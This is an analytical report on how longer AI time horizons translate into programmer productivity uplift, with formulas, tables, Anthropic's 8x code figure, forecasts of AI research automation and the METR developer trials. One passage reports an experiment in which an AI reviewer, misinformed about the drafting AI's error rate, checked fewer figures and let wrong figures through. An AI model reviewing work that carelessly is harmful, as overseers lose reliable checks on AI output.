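Most of the time goes to instructing the AI on the shortest tasks and to redoing its failed work on the longest. If the AI has a two-hour horizon, an eight-hour task takes 437 minutes on average, of which 384 are spent redoing failed work. On tasks longer than about 17 hours, the programmer would be better off without the AI, because it nearly always fails and the time spent reviewing its work is wasted.

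The peak comes where the saving from spreading out the instructions exactly balances the added risk of failure. Setting the derivative to zero gives

best task length = H/(√(H/5) − 1)

peak uplift = 1/(0.1 + 2√(5/H) − 5/H)

The best task length is well below the horizon, at about a quarter of it when the horizon is two hours and 8% when it is 16 hours. The chance of failure at the best length is √(5/H), or 20% and 7% for these two horizons. A programmer therefore gets the largest speed-up by delegating tasks that the AI usually gets right, so the 80% or 90% horizon is a better guide than the 50% one. However, the statistical models disagree about this part of the curve. The peak speed-ups for the two horizons would be 2.4x and 4.6x with a constant hazard, but 1.9x and 3.3x with a declining hazard and a *k* of 0.6.

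When the horizon grows eightfold, peak uplift only doubles, from 2.1x to 4.2x. Excess uplift rises from 1.1 to 3.2, about one and a half doublings, while the horizon doubles three times. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, excess uplift on the best tasks would double about every seven months over this range, and more slowly as uplift approached the 10x limit.

How much uplift grows also depends heavily on the length of the tasks measured. As the horizon goes from two hours to 16, excess uplift grows by only about a third on ten-minute tasks but nearly thirteenfold on eight-hour tasks, from 0.10 to 1.25, because it starts close to zero there. The same improvement in AI could therefore produce a very short or a very long doubling time, depending on the tasks chosen.

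If a programmer can divide an eight-hour job into 16 half-hour tasks and delegate each one separately, each task takes 14 minutes with an assistant that has a two-hour horizon. The job then takes 224 minutes, an uplift of 2.1x instead of the 1.1x from delegating it whole. But METR's definition of a long task requires parts that depend on one another, and the time spent planning the division and fitting the results together would reduce the gain.

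The formula should use the AI's horizon on the programmer's own work, which may be much shorter than its horizon on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored many of their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and changing surroundings, and found that AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Greenblatt estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two to three times shorter than on METR's suite. Cutting a 16-hour horizon to a third, or five hours and 20 minutes, lowers peak uplift from 4.2x to 3.0x. The peak would be 1.3x with the 33-fold gap that Naam found for OpenAI.

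Expertise has a similar effect, because METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers take. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon would be between 53 minutes and a little over three hours for a maintainer, and the formula would give a peak uplift of 1.6x to 2.5x.

These gaps reduce the level of uplift but don't necessarily slow its growth. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* proposes that a "messiness tax" shortens AI's horizon by a constant factor, leaving the doubling time unchanged. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on their more and less messy tasks, which supports this proposal, but Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than METR's trend is evidence against it.

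### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows how peak uplift responds when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Peak with a 2-hour horizon | Peak with a 16-hour horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original formula | 2.1x | 4.2x |
| Review takes 1% of the manual time | 2.7x | 6.7x |
| Review takes 28% of the manual time | 1.5x | 2.4x |
| Programmer waits idle for 20% of the manual time | 1.5x | 2.3x |
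| Two independent attempts, with free tests to pick a good one | 3.5x | 6.6x |
| A failed attempt saves half the work | 2.9x | 5.1x |
| A failed attempt adds a quarter to the work | 1.9x | 3.9x |

Quick automatic checking raises the upper limit on uplift from 10x to 100x, but with a two-hour horizon the peak barely moves, because most of the time lost goes to failures. Such checking helps much more once the AI is reliable, but it saves time only if work that passes the tests is good. Using another AI as the reviewer adds risks. In Lijo's experiment with briefs based on company filings, an AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief when told that the AI writing the drafts erred ten times less often than it really did. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true error rate.

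Running several agents on different tasks does not raise the original figures, because the formula already assumes that the programmer never waits. A programmer who sat idle for a fifth of the manual time would get an uplift of 1.5x or 2.3x, and parallel agents could at best restore this to 2.1x or 4.2x. If switching between agents took an extra five minutes per task, the peaks would be 1.7x and 3.4x. The 10x limit remains because one person still has to review everything.

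Parallel work can also overload the reviewer. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose tasks wait in a queue for human attention, and some AI errors get past review and come back as rework. AI can relieve an overloaded team only if review plus expected rework takes less time than doing the tasks by hand. Even when AI lowers the average time per task, a few very long repairs can slow the queue. In the model, as the queue grows, the reviewer does best by checking fewer outputs and checking them less thoroughly.

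Several agents could instead attempt the same task. With a two-hour horizon, a second attempt would raise the peak uplift from 2.1x to 3.5x if failures were independent and tests could identify a good result at no cost. If the second agent always failed where the first did, there would be no gain. In METR's data, repeated runs strongly tend to give the same result. According to Zhao, Fithian and a co-author found that a model's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

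Partial credit for failed attempts matters most on long tasks. If a failed attempt leaves half the work usable, uplift on an eight-hour task for a model with a two-hour horizon rises from 1.1x to 2.0x. If untangling bad code after a failure makes the task take a quarter longer than doing it from scratch, uplift falls to 0.9x.

### Very large tasks that are easy to verify

Greenblatt makes the strongest case that uplift can keep growing on long tasks. He considers software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas, such as building a faster replacement for an existing program. The AI can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat this for a very long time. A mistake seldom ends the attempt, because the tests reveal it and the AI can try again. Separate AIs can write additional tests to reduce the risk of basing the whole project on one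 faulty set.

In March 2026 Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% horizon on such tasks between one month and several years, assuming a budget similar to what a person would cost. He thought this was about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, though he had previously expected it to be about four times. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), a project METR developed with Epoch AI, also presents evidence that AI can do some coding tasks that would take a person weeks.

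Greenblatt tested two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He used a scaffold he had written, a program that organises the work of AI agents. Two hours of guidance for three months of work, or about 500 hours, would imply an uplift of around 250x. That figure greatly overstates the time saved, because it leaves out the time he spent building the scaffold, reminding the AI of its priorities and urging it to continue when it stopped too early. Both programs had low-quality code. One came close to beating a commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features, and the other looked likely to end up mostly worse than the best free alternative.

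These projects have more favorable values for several terms in the illustrative formula. If the AI's horizon is 20 times as long as on ordinary tasks and review takes 1% of the manual time, peak uplift rises from 2.1x to 10x for an AI whose ordinary horizon is two hours, and from 4.2x to 24x for one whose ordinary horizon is 16 hours. These higher peaks come at task lengths of about two hours and five hours, respectively. The formula still predicts a decline on longer tasks because it counts a failed attempt as worthless, but Greenblatt's unfinished programs contained months of useful work. If most failures are like that, uplift could keep rising far beyond the formula's peak.

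Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be more like hours or days. His results were also weaker on work that needed judgment. On an AI research task where the starting point was already well optimised, the AI made only a few days' to slightly over a week's progress, mainly because it was poor at finding and choosing ideas. On fairly simple safety research projects, it did pieces of work that would take a person a day to a few weeks. He often made up for its poor judgment by having it do the work more thoroughly than necessary.

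Greenblatt thinks only a modest part of current AI research is easy to verify and needs few new ideas. Building internal tools and writing faster versions of a precisely specified experiment often qualify. Much of the rest requires expensive training runs to check, or taste in choosing and interpreting experiments. He therefore expects that very high performance on the easily verified tasks alone would speed up AI companies moderately, until the remaining work limited further gains.

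## From single tasks to a whole job

Programmers also attend meetings, plan, read other people's code and decide what to build. An assistant can make some tasks ten times faster without speeding up any of this other work, so uplift on a whole job is usually well below uplift on the tasks AI does best. The gap depends on how much of the week AI speeds up and on what people do with the hours it frees.

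### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that making one part of a computation faster achieves little if the computer spends most of its time on the other parts. The same arithmetic applies to people. If a share *a* of working time becomes *s* times as fast, and the person goes on doing the same tasks as before, then

uplift = 1 / (1 − a + a/s)

Here, 1 − a is the share of the original time spent on work that AI doesn't speed up, and a/s is the time the rest takes once AI makes it *s* times faster. Uplift can't exceed 1/(1 − a) however large *s* becomes, so completely automating half the work gives only a 2x uplift.

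| Share of time that AI speeds up | 2x faster | 5x faster | 20x faster | Takes no time at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.7x | 1.9x | 2x |
| 80% | 1.7x | 2.8x | 4.2x | 5x |
| 90% | 1.8x | 3.6x | 6.9x | 10x |
| 95% | 1.9x | 4.2x | 10.3x | 20x |

When AI covers only half the work, speeding up that half soon adds little to overall productivity, and further gains have to come from using AI for more of the week's work. Anthropic has already reached this limit, and human code review is now its bottleneck.

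By Amdahl's law, uplift also grows more slowly across a whole job than on single tasks. The illustrative formula for single tasks gave a peak uplift of 2.1x for an assistant with a two-hour horizon and 4.2x for one with a 16-hour horizon. If tasks of the ideal length filled half of a programmer's week and AI didn't speed up the other half, overall uplift would be 1.36x and 1.61x, respectively. Excess uplift would therefore rise from 0.36 to 0.61, about three quarters of a doubling, while the horizon doubled three times. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, excess uplift would double in about 14 months across the whole job, compared with seven on the tasks of ideal length.

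### When people rearrange their time

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but a programmer who saves time on coding can use it to write more code or to work on whatever is now the bottleneck. The better choice depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. Extra code adds little without more of the other work when σ is low, but can largely replace that work when σ is high.

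Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that converts amounts of different kinds of work into value. The simplest common one is the Cobb–Douglas function:

value = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that coding took before AI, the same quantity as *a* in Amdahl's law. Under this function, the best division of time stays the same no matter how fast coding becomes. A programmer who codes *s* times as fast therefore produces *s* times as much code and the same amount of everything else, and uplift is s^β. For METR's engineer, who split the day between documents and pull requests, β is one half.

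The Cobb–Douglas function has an elasticity of 1. A more general version, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, allows any value:

value = [β × code^ρ + (1−β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

If people always divide their time in the most valuable way, it follows that

uplift = [(1−β) + β × s^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, this formula is Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes s^β. As σ approaches infinity, people move all their time to the faster task and the uplift is s. The next table shows the uplift if coding took half of working time before AI.

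| Speed-up on coding | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| 5x | 1.7x | 1.8x | 1.9x | 2.2x | 3x |
| 20x | 1.9x | 2.2x | 2.7x | 4.5x | 10.5x |
| 100x | 2.0x | 2.4x | 3.3x | 10x | 50.5x |
| Unlimited | 2x | 2.5x | 4x | unlimited | unlimited |

If the elasticity σ is below 1, uplift has a ceiling, so excess uplift must eventually stop doubling even if coding keeps getting faster. If σ is 1, excess uplift keeps growing, but in the long run it takes twice as long to double as the coding speed-up does. If σ is 2, excess uplift is exactly half the excess speed-up on coding, so the two have the same doubling time.

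Timesheets can reveal the elasticity, σ. When coding becomes s times faster, the ratio of coding time to other time changes by a factor of s^(σ−1), so if coding becomes five times faster and falls from half of the week to a third, σ is about 0.57. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, recommends observing time shares both before and after AI for this reason, and shows how misleading a single share can be. Suppose AI gives a 5x speed-up on tasks that take 10% of the time. If these tasks are perfect complements to the rest (σ = 0), output rises by 8.7% if the 10% was measured before AI, and by 40% if it was measured with AI. If σ = 2, the gain is 40% for the share before AI and 8.7% for the share with AI. The date of the timesheet makes no difference only if σ = 1, in which case the gain is 17.5%.

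Anthropic's economy-wide estimate depends on the choice of elasticity. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) reconstructs it as a 5x speed-up on 11% of work with an elasticity of 1, which gives a productivity gain of roughly 17%. The same speed-up on the same share of work would give about 10% under Amdahl's law and 44% with an elasticity of 2.

Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up substitutes, such as fact checks and literature reviews that people would otherwise skip, but doubts that one elasticity can describe very large speed-ups. Suppose someone discovers how to turn lead into gold and the price of gold falls by 99%. Households spent almost nothing on gold before, so a calculation from their old budgets shows almost no benefit. But if they now spend 1% of their income on gold, everything they buy would have cost nearly twice their income at the old prices. The CES formula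 misses gains from new tasks in the same way. A task that took no time before AI has a β of zero, so it adds nothing to uplift, even if people now do it all day and find it moderately useful.

The elasticity also depends on whose work it describes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that if every firm's tasks are strict complements but some firms use AI better than others, the economy as a whole behaves as a CES function. An elasticity estimated for an industry may therefore be too high for a single team. These formulas all use averages, which Bartolucci and Vivo consider inadequate for a workflow where jobs arrive over time and compete for the same people's attention.

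### Eight times as much code

We can apply these formulas to the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reports for its engineers. Lines merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025.

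In July 2026 Kwa asked what serial uplift the 8x implies. His basic calculation assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI does nothing for the other half, that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and that people divide their time so as to get the most research done. With *M* for the growth in code and *U* for uplift, the Cobb–Douglas function gives

U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

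The assumption that coding took half the time is roughly the median of what people Kwa asks find reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. Uplift would be 1.9x if coding took 30% of the time and 4.3x if it took 70%. It would exceed 2x only if coding took more than a third of the time.

The elasticity matters surprisingly little. Code output grows by the coding speed-up per hour multiplied by the change in hours spent coding, so different combinations of the two could produce 8x. Kwa worked out which combination goes with each elasticity:

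| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding with AI | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If σ is low, researchers move time away from coding, so each remaining hour of coding must produce far more than eight times as much code. They gain less from each increase in coding speed, but the total speed-up is very large. If σ is high, they spend more hours coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the 8x increase in code output. According to METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, these opposing effects almost cancel.

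The size of each effect is visible in an approximation that holds when σ is near 1:

change in ln U ≈ β(1−β) × [−ln M + (ln M)²/2] × (σ−1)

The first term in the square brackets comes from the smaller coding speed-up that a higher σ implies, and the second comes from the greater benefit of any given speed-up. They cancel when ln *M* is 2, so *M* is e², or about 7.39. Anthropic's figure of 8x happens to be close to this, so the brackets contain only 0.08, and raising σ by 1 changes uplift by about 2%.

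The cancellation fails with other figures. If code output had grown 20-fold, Kwa's equations would give an uplift of 3.4x with σ at 0.5 and 6.0x with σ at 2. Estimates that start from coding speed are also less reliable than those that start from code output. An 8x speed-up per hour implies an uplift of anything from 2.2x to 4.5x over the same range of elasticities. Kwa therefore prefers to measure code output, provided people allocate their time sensibly.

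A doubling time needs at least two measurements, so the coincidence doesn't help in estimating it. Kwa puts code output at 2.5x the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8x in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.0x in the second. With the Cobb–Douglas function, uplift goes from 1.58x to 2.41x to 2.83x, so excess uplift doubles about every 3.6 months over the whole period. The doubling time is 4.7 months with σ at 0.5 and 2.9 months with σ at 2, because the 2.5x figure is far from e² and the uplift calculated from it depends on the elasticity. Growth was also very uneven, with excess uplift rising 2.4-fold in the first step, when staff had Mythos Preview, and only 1.3-fold in the second.

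### How substitutable is code?

The eightfold increase in code also rules out very low elasticities (σ), if Kwa's other assumptions are right. Under Amdahl's law, researchers who spent half their time coding could at most double their output of everything, so they would have no use for eight times as much code. At σ = 0.3, they would now spend 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausibly low. He concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

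In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found evidence consistent with a much lower elasticity, 0.25. Among the more than 100,000 developers they studied on the code-hosting site GitHub, AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180% but releases by only 30%. In Kwa's equations, producing eight times as much code at that elasticity would require a coding speed-up of about 270x, and coding would fall to 1.5% of the week.

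Part of the disagreement arises because the two elasticities describe different things. Kwa's is between coding and everything else a researcher does. Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity between the output of one stage of software production and the human effort at the next, such as a pull request and its review. Code can be a poor substitute for review and still be a fairly good substitute for other parts of research, for example if a quick experiment settles a question that would have taken long thought.

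Anthropic's staff may instead be writing more code than is useful. With σ at 0.25 and a 20x coding speed-up, people who allocated their time well would produce 3.8 times as much code as before. If they produce eight times as much, the extra code is evidence of poor allocation and little evidence of uplift. The total number of lines isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. Kwa suggests recording how Anthropic's researchers divide their time, which would help.

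### Correcting the 8x

Kwa also tried dividing coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work instead of treating all code alike. He treated the two as complements (σ = 0.5) and assumed that AI speeds up high-stakes work by only the cube root of its speed-up on low-stakes work. If coding time was originally split equally between the two, an 8x rise in total lines requires speed-ups of 22.6x for low-stakes work and 2.8x for high-stakes work. Much of the new code is then the less valuable, low-stakes kind, and uplift is 2.49x. Uplift is between 2.33x and 2.66x across the splits he considers plausible, from 30% to 90% low-stakes.

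Adjusting for verbosity could lower this further. Kwa uses METR's early-2025 trial for a central, admittedly sketchy, estimate that AI makes code 1.83 times as long. Dividing by this figure leaves 4.4 times as much code. Combined with the split into low and high stakes, that gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x. He doubts that verbosity explains much of the recent growth, since AI already wrote most of the code when output was at 2.5x. But researchers who code very fast may stop reading what they merge, which could make the code more bloated.

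Some of the code may also be barely useful. The CES function already allows for diminishing returns, so Kwa would make a further deduction only if there is more such code than those returns predict. That could happen if people enjoy coding with AI and do too much of it. He expects this problem to grow with uplift, whereas verbosity is closer to a constant factor. His colleague Nate Rush gives these objections more weight. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has closer to 2.5 times as much real code, and "the argument falls apart". He still finds a 2x uplift for a single researcher plausible, but would not infer it from one metric.

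| Assumption | Implied uplift |
| --- | --- |
| All code alike, 8x as much | 2.83x |
| AI speeds up high-stakes code less | 2.33x to 2.66x |
| The same, with AI code 1.83 times as wordy | 1.84x to 2.08x |
| Rush's 2.5x real code, all alike | 1.58x |
| 8x code, and AI also speeds up other work 1.3x | 3.22x |

How Anthropic counts contributors is a smaller worry. The 8x figure is an average over everyone who wrote code in the preceding twelve months, so it does not describe the median engineer. It would also rise if occasional contributors stopped coding, though Kwa thinks this is unlikely.

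Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably speed up Anthropic's researchers by more than 2x, with about 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. The case for exceeding 2x is weaker than the case for a substantial speed-up, because either a modest correction for wordiness or a β of one third would lower the estimate to 2x.

With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour, an uplift of 2.83x would make research and development 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of 2.5x would make it 1.66 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's later investigation of Anthropic as implying a similar acceleration due to AI, 1.7x. The agreement is weak confirmation because Kwa's code data are several months older and METR's estimate has a wide range.

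### From time horizon to uplift

Counting code cannot show how longer time horizons affect uplift, because that depends on how much more of the job AI can take over as its horizon grows. Kwa had given most of the answer in February 2026 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model at the time.

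It uses Amdahl's law in its simplest form. AI does a fraction *f* of the work so fast that it never holds anything up, and people do the rest. Then

uplift = 1/(1−f)

excess uplift = f/(1−f)

Excess uplift is thus the odds of automation, the ratio of work AI can do to work it can't. If AI does 80% of the work, the odds are 4 to 1, so excess uplift is 4 and uplift is 5x. Here *f* is a fraction of the hours the work took before AI, so Claude's 80% share of Anthropic's merged code doesn't mean *f* is 80%. Coding is only part of the job, and people still spend time directing and reviewing what Claude writes.

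The model makes *f* a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Kwa chose this curve because it is the simplest one that stays between 0 and 1. It also fits his intuition that, once AI does more than half the work, each further step in capability should automate a constant fraction of what remains.

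If the time horizon rises as a fixed power of effective compute, the same curve applies to the horizon. Let *H* be the horizon, *H½* the horizon at which AI can do half the work, and *k* a number that sets how quickly automation spreads:

1. The fraction automated is f = 1/(1 + (H½/H)^k).
2. The fraction left to people is 1 − f = 1/(1 + (H/H½)^k).
3. Uplift is 1/(1−f) = 1 + (H/H½)^k.
4. Excess uplift is (H/H½)^k.

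Excess uplift therefore scales as the horizon to the power *k*, and it grows exponentially whenever the horizon does. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, excess uplift doubles every *D*/*k* months. The two are proportional, and double together, only when *k* is 1.

One way to interpret *k* is to suppose that AI automates exactly the tasks shorter than its horizon. Then *f* is the share of working hours spent on such tasks, and *k* depends on how widely task lengths vary. If most hours go into tasks of similar length, *k* is high, and automation comes quickly once the horizon reaches that length. Each doubling of the horizon automates only a little more of the job when hours are spread across tasks lasting from minutes to months, so *k* is low in that case.

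Here, the horizon is measured on the job's own tasks. A constant messiness tax would therefore not change the doubling time of excess uplift, but slower growth in that horizon would lengthen it.

### Kwa's numbers and Lifland's correction

In an online discussion of the model with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Kwa supposed that AI could do at most 20% of AI research work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% at the start of 2026, while horizons grew about eightfold. He derived the second figure from an uplift of 1.6x, which he took to be the AI Futures Project's median estimate.

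Excess uplift then rose from 0.25 to 0.6, or 1.26 doublings. The horizon doubled three times, so excess uplift doubled once for roughly every 2.4 doublings of the horizon. If horizons double every four months, excess uplift doubles about every 9.5 months. Here *k* is 0.42, which on the interpretation above would mean that the middle half of working hours goes into tasks whose lengths span a range of about 185 to 1, such as ten minutes to 31 hours. That seems believable for a research engineer.

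Lifland replied that the 1.6x was out of date and should have been 1.8x. He added that the figure was for parallel uplift (more engineers, not faster ones), and that the AI Futures Project's model takes the square root of parallel uplift to get serial uplift. Kwa's model also uses parallel uplift, so only the first correction affects his calculation. The next table shows the effect of both corrections, and of a lower starting figure.

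| Inputs | Uplift at start of 2025 | Uplift at start of 2026 | Doubling time of excess uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kwa's original figures | 1.25x | 1.6x | 9.5 months |
| Lifland's 1.8x | 1.25x | 1.8x | 7.2 months |
| The same, as serial uplift | 1.12x | 1.34x | 7.8 months |
| Lifland's 1.8x, with 10% automated in 2025 | 1.11x | 1.8x | 4.2 months |
| Lifland's 1.8x, with 5% automated in 2025 | 1.05x | 1.8x | 3.1 months |

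Since Kwa said "at most" 20%, a doubling time of 9.5 months is the slowest growth his figures allow. The lower starting values fit his wording equally well, and they shorten the doubling time much more than Lifland's correction does. Starting from 1.05x instead of 1.25x at the start of 2025 shortens the doubling time from seven months to three, though the difference between those starting values would be hard to detect in most studies.

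The February model's assumptions imply a similarly broad range. METR puts annual growth at 5x for algorithmic efficiency and 2.6x for computing power, so effective compute grows 13x a year. Kwa thought that going from 50% to 73% automation, which raises excess uplift from 1 to about 2.7, would take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. At 13x a year, excess uplift would double every 4.9 to 13.6 months.

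These doubling times hold only while effective compute grows at that rate, and in the full model the rate changes. The efficiency of algorithms, *S*, improves according to

rate of improvement in S = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−δ)

where *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, and δ measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. Automation frees people for the remaining work, so efficiency improves faster, and this in turn leads to more automation. Slower growth in staff and chips, which Kwa assumes from 2029, pulls the other way. The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. The date depends most on δ and on how much effective compute it takes to automate more work. Kwa could not usefully test the model on earlier years, because there was so little automation before 2025.

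Lifland doubted that there was enough evidence to say whether automation follows a logistic curve, and Kwa agreed that better data were needed. Two points a year apart can determine how steep a logistic curve is, but not whether automation follows one.

### How long growth stays exponential

Excess uplift grows exponentially only if automated work takes people no time and the share of work done by AI approaches 100% without ever reaching it.

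If people must review everything AI does, and review takes a tenth of the manual time, as in the illustrative formula for single tasks, excess uplift grows more slowly as automation spreads, and the same 10x limit applies. The AI Futures Project instead drops the assumption that people will always be better at some important coding tasks, which it considers unrealistic. Its logistic curve therefore approaches a level above 100%, 105% by default. Excess uplift then grows roughly exponentially at first, but its doubling time shortens as full automation approaches.

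The table compares the three cases, where *r* is (H/H½)^k. Uplift is 1 + r in Kwa's model, (1 + r)/(1 + 0.1r) with review, and (1 + r)/(1 − 0.05r) with a ceiling of 105%.

| r | Kwa's model | With 10% review time | With a 105% ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.25x | 1.22x | 1.27x |
| 1 | 2x | 1.8x | 2.1x |
| 4 | 5x | 3.6x | 6.3x |
| 8 | 9x | 5x | 15x |
| 16 | 17x | 6.5x | 85x |

The last column exaggerates the final acceleration, because automated tasks in the AI Futures Project's full model still run at a finite speed. Up to an uplift of about 2x, the three cases are too close for any survey of programmers to distinguish. With Kwa's *k* of 0.42, going from 2x to the row where the cases give 5x, 9x and 15x takes about seven more doublings of the horizon, or a little over two years if each doubling takes four months.

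## Evidence that compares shorter with longer tasks

To test directly whether uplift grows with task length, researchers would take tasks of many lengths at one date, randomly choose the ones on which programmers may use AI, and compare the time saved on short and long tasks. METR's developer trials come closest. Most other evidence comes from records of work that people chose to hand to AI. Nobody knows how long that work would have taken without AI, so researchers usually ask an AI model to estimate it.

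### What the developer trials can detect

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The 16 developers who did them had worked on the same open-source projects for five years on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

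That sample is barely large enough to distinguish a slowdown from no effect, and it is too small for a useful comparison by length. Splitting the tasks into a shorter and a longer half makes the estimate for each half √2 times as noisy as the estimate for the whole sample, and the difference between the halves twice as noisy. To have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance, uplift on the longer half would have to be about 1.6 times uplift on the shorter half, for example 1.05x against 0.67x. The illustrative formula for single tasks predicts smaller differences. With a two-hour horizon, it gives 2.1x for half-hour tasks and 1.6x for two-hour tasks, a factor of 1.3. The split could also miss a peak at medium lengths, because tasks near the peak would fall in both halves.

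An independent reanalysis of METR's later trial, from late 2025, addresses the question more directly. Before METR randomly assigned each task to allow or disallow AI, developers estimated how long it would take with and without AI. The reanalysis regresses the logarithm of completion time on the logarithm of the expected time without AI and on whether the developer could use AI. AI cut completion time by about 6% across the whole sample (a 1.06x uplift), by 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour (1.14x), and by 5% on the other tasks (1.05x).

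The result is consistent with the claim that longer tasks gain more, but an expected saving of an hour is a poor measure of task length. A task that would take 50 minutes by hand cannot qualify. A two-hour task qualifies only if the developer expects AI to halve the time, while a ten-hour task qualifies with an expected saving of just 10%. A six-hour task with an expected saving of 30 minutes falls in the group that gained less. The split therefore mixes task length with the developer's confidence in AI. That confidence was misplaced in the first trial, where Becker and colleagues found that developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%.

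The one-hour threshold also came from some experimentation. The raw difference between the two estimates had given odd results, and the analyst then looked for a cut-off that gave a large contrast, to see how much selection might matter. That is a reasonable way to explore an upper limit, but it makes the difference between 5% and 12% look larger than it would with an arbitrary cut-off.

Even taken at face value, the difference could easily be due to chance. It is about two thirds of a standard error, judging by the intervals METR published for this trial and assuming two groups of equal size. Detecting an effect that small with reasonable certainty would take roughly 18 times as many tasks. A better test would let the effect of AI vary with the logarithm of the expected manual time, which would directly estimate how much uplift changes each time task length doubles, but it would still need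 a much larger sample.

Some tasks are also missing from the data. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The reanalysis roughly adjusts for this by assuming that half the tasks and developers are missing and that those would have shown gains near the top of the observed range. This raises the estimated time saving from 6% to about 20%, a 1.25x speedup. Most of the increase comes from assuming that the missing developers resemble the one with the largest estimated gain, 25%. Adjusting for missing tasks alone would raise the estimate to only about 10%.

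### When a model guesses the manual time

Anthropic's estimate that Claude cuts the time for individual tasks by about 80% is based on many more tasks than any trial, but Claude also estimated how long each task would have taken a person alone. Conversation records also leave out any time the user later spent checking and fixing the work, which is likely to be longest for long tasks.

An average saving of 80% doesn't show whether long tasks gain more than short ones. Sorting the conversations by length can create a trend where none exists, because the model's estimate of manual time would serve as both the task's length and the numerator of its uplift. Suppose every task in a sample takes two hours by hand and 30 minutes with AI, a true uplift of 4x, but the model estimates four hours by hand for half of them and one hour for the rest. The "four-hour tasks" would then show an uplift of 8x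 and the "one-hour tasks" an uplift of 2x, although all the tasks take equally long. The geometric mean would still be 4x, so random errors can leave the overall figure roughly right and still make uplift appear to rise steeply with length.

Errors of this size are realistic. METR found that model estimates based on full records of coding sessions agreed with human estimates of the same tasks to within a factor of 2 to 3. An analyst could use one model's estimates to determine task length and another's to determine uplift, but this would remove the false trend only if the two models' errors were independent.

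### Epoch AI's study of the Codex repository

Epoch AI made the same kind of guess for 7,524 public pull requests that about 500 accounts contributed to the code of Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read each pull request's description, its commit messages and a sample of the changed code. Each model then estimated how many hours one experienced engineer would need to produce the same change without AI.

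Epoch AI took the median of the three estimates and divided it evenly among the days people worked on the change. It then added up each person's shares for each calendar day to get a total per "contributor-day". The main results cover 41 core contributors. Epoch AI left out six pull requests that imported code from elsewhere or restored code that engineers had removed, because the models' estimates would have counted work already done as the contributor's own.

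| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more | 90% interval for 24 hours or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% | 0.7–5.8% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% | 0.3–1.8% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% | 0.5–2.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 4.1–6.5% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% | 6.8–9.9% |

The headline comparison is 8% against 2% a year earlier, but that 2% represents only two contributor-days. The share has risen nearly twelvefold since the third quarter of 2025, when there were three such days out of 422. The intervals are too narrow because they treat all days as independent, even though the same 41 people supply every day.

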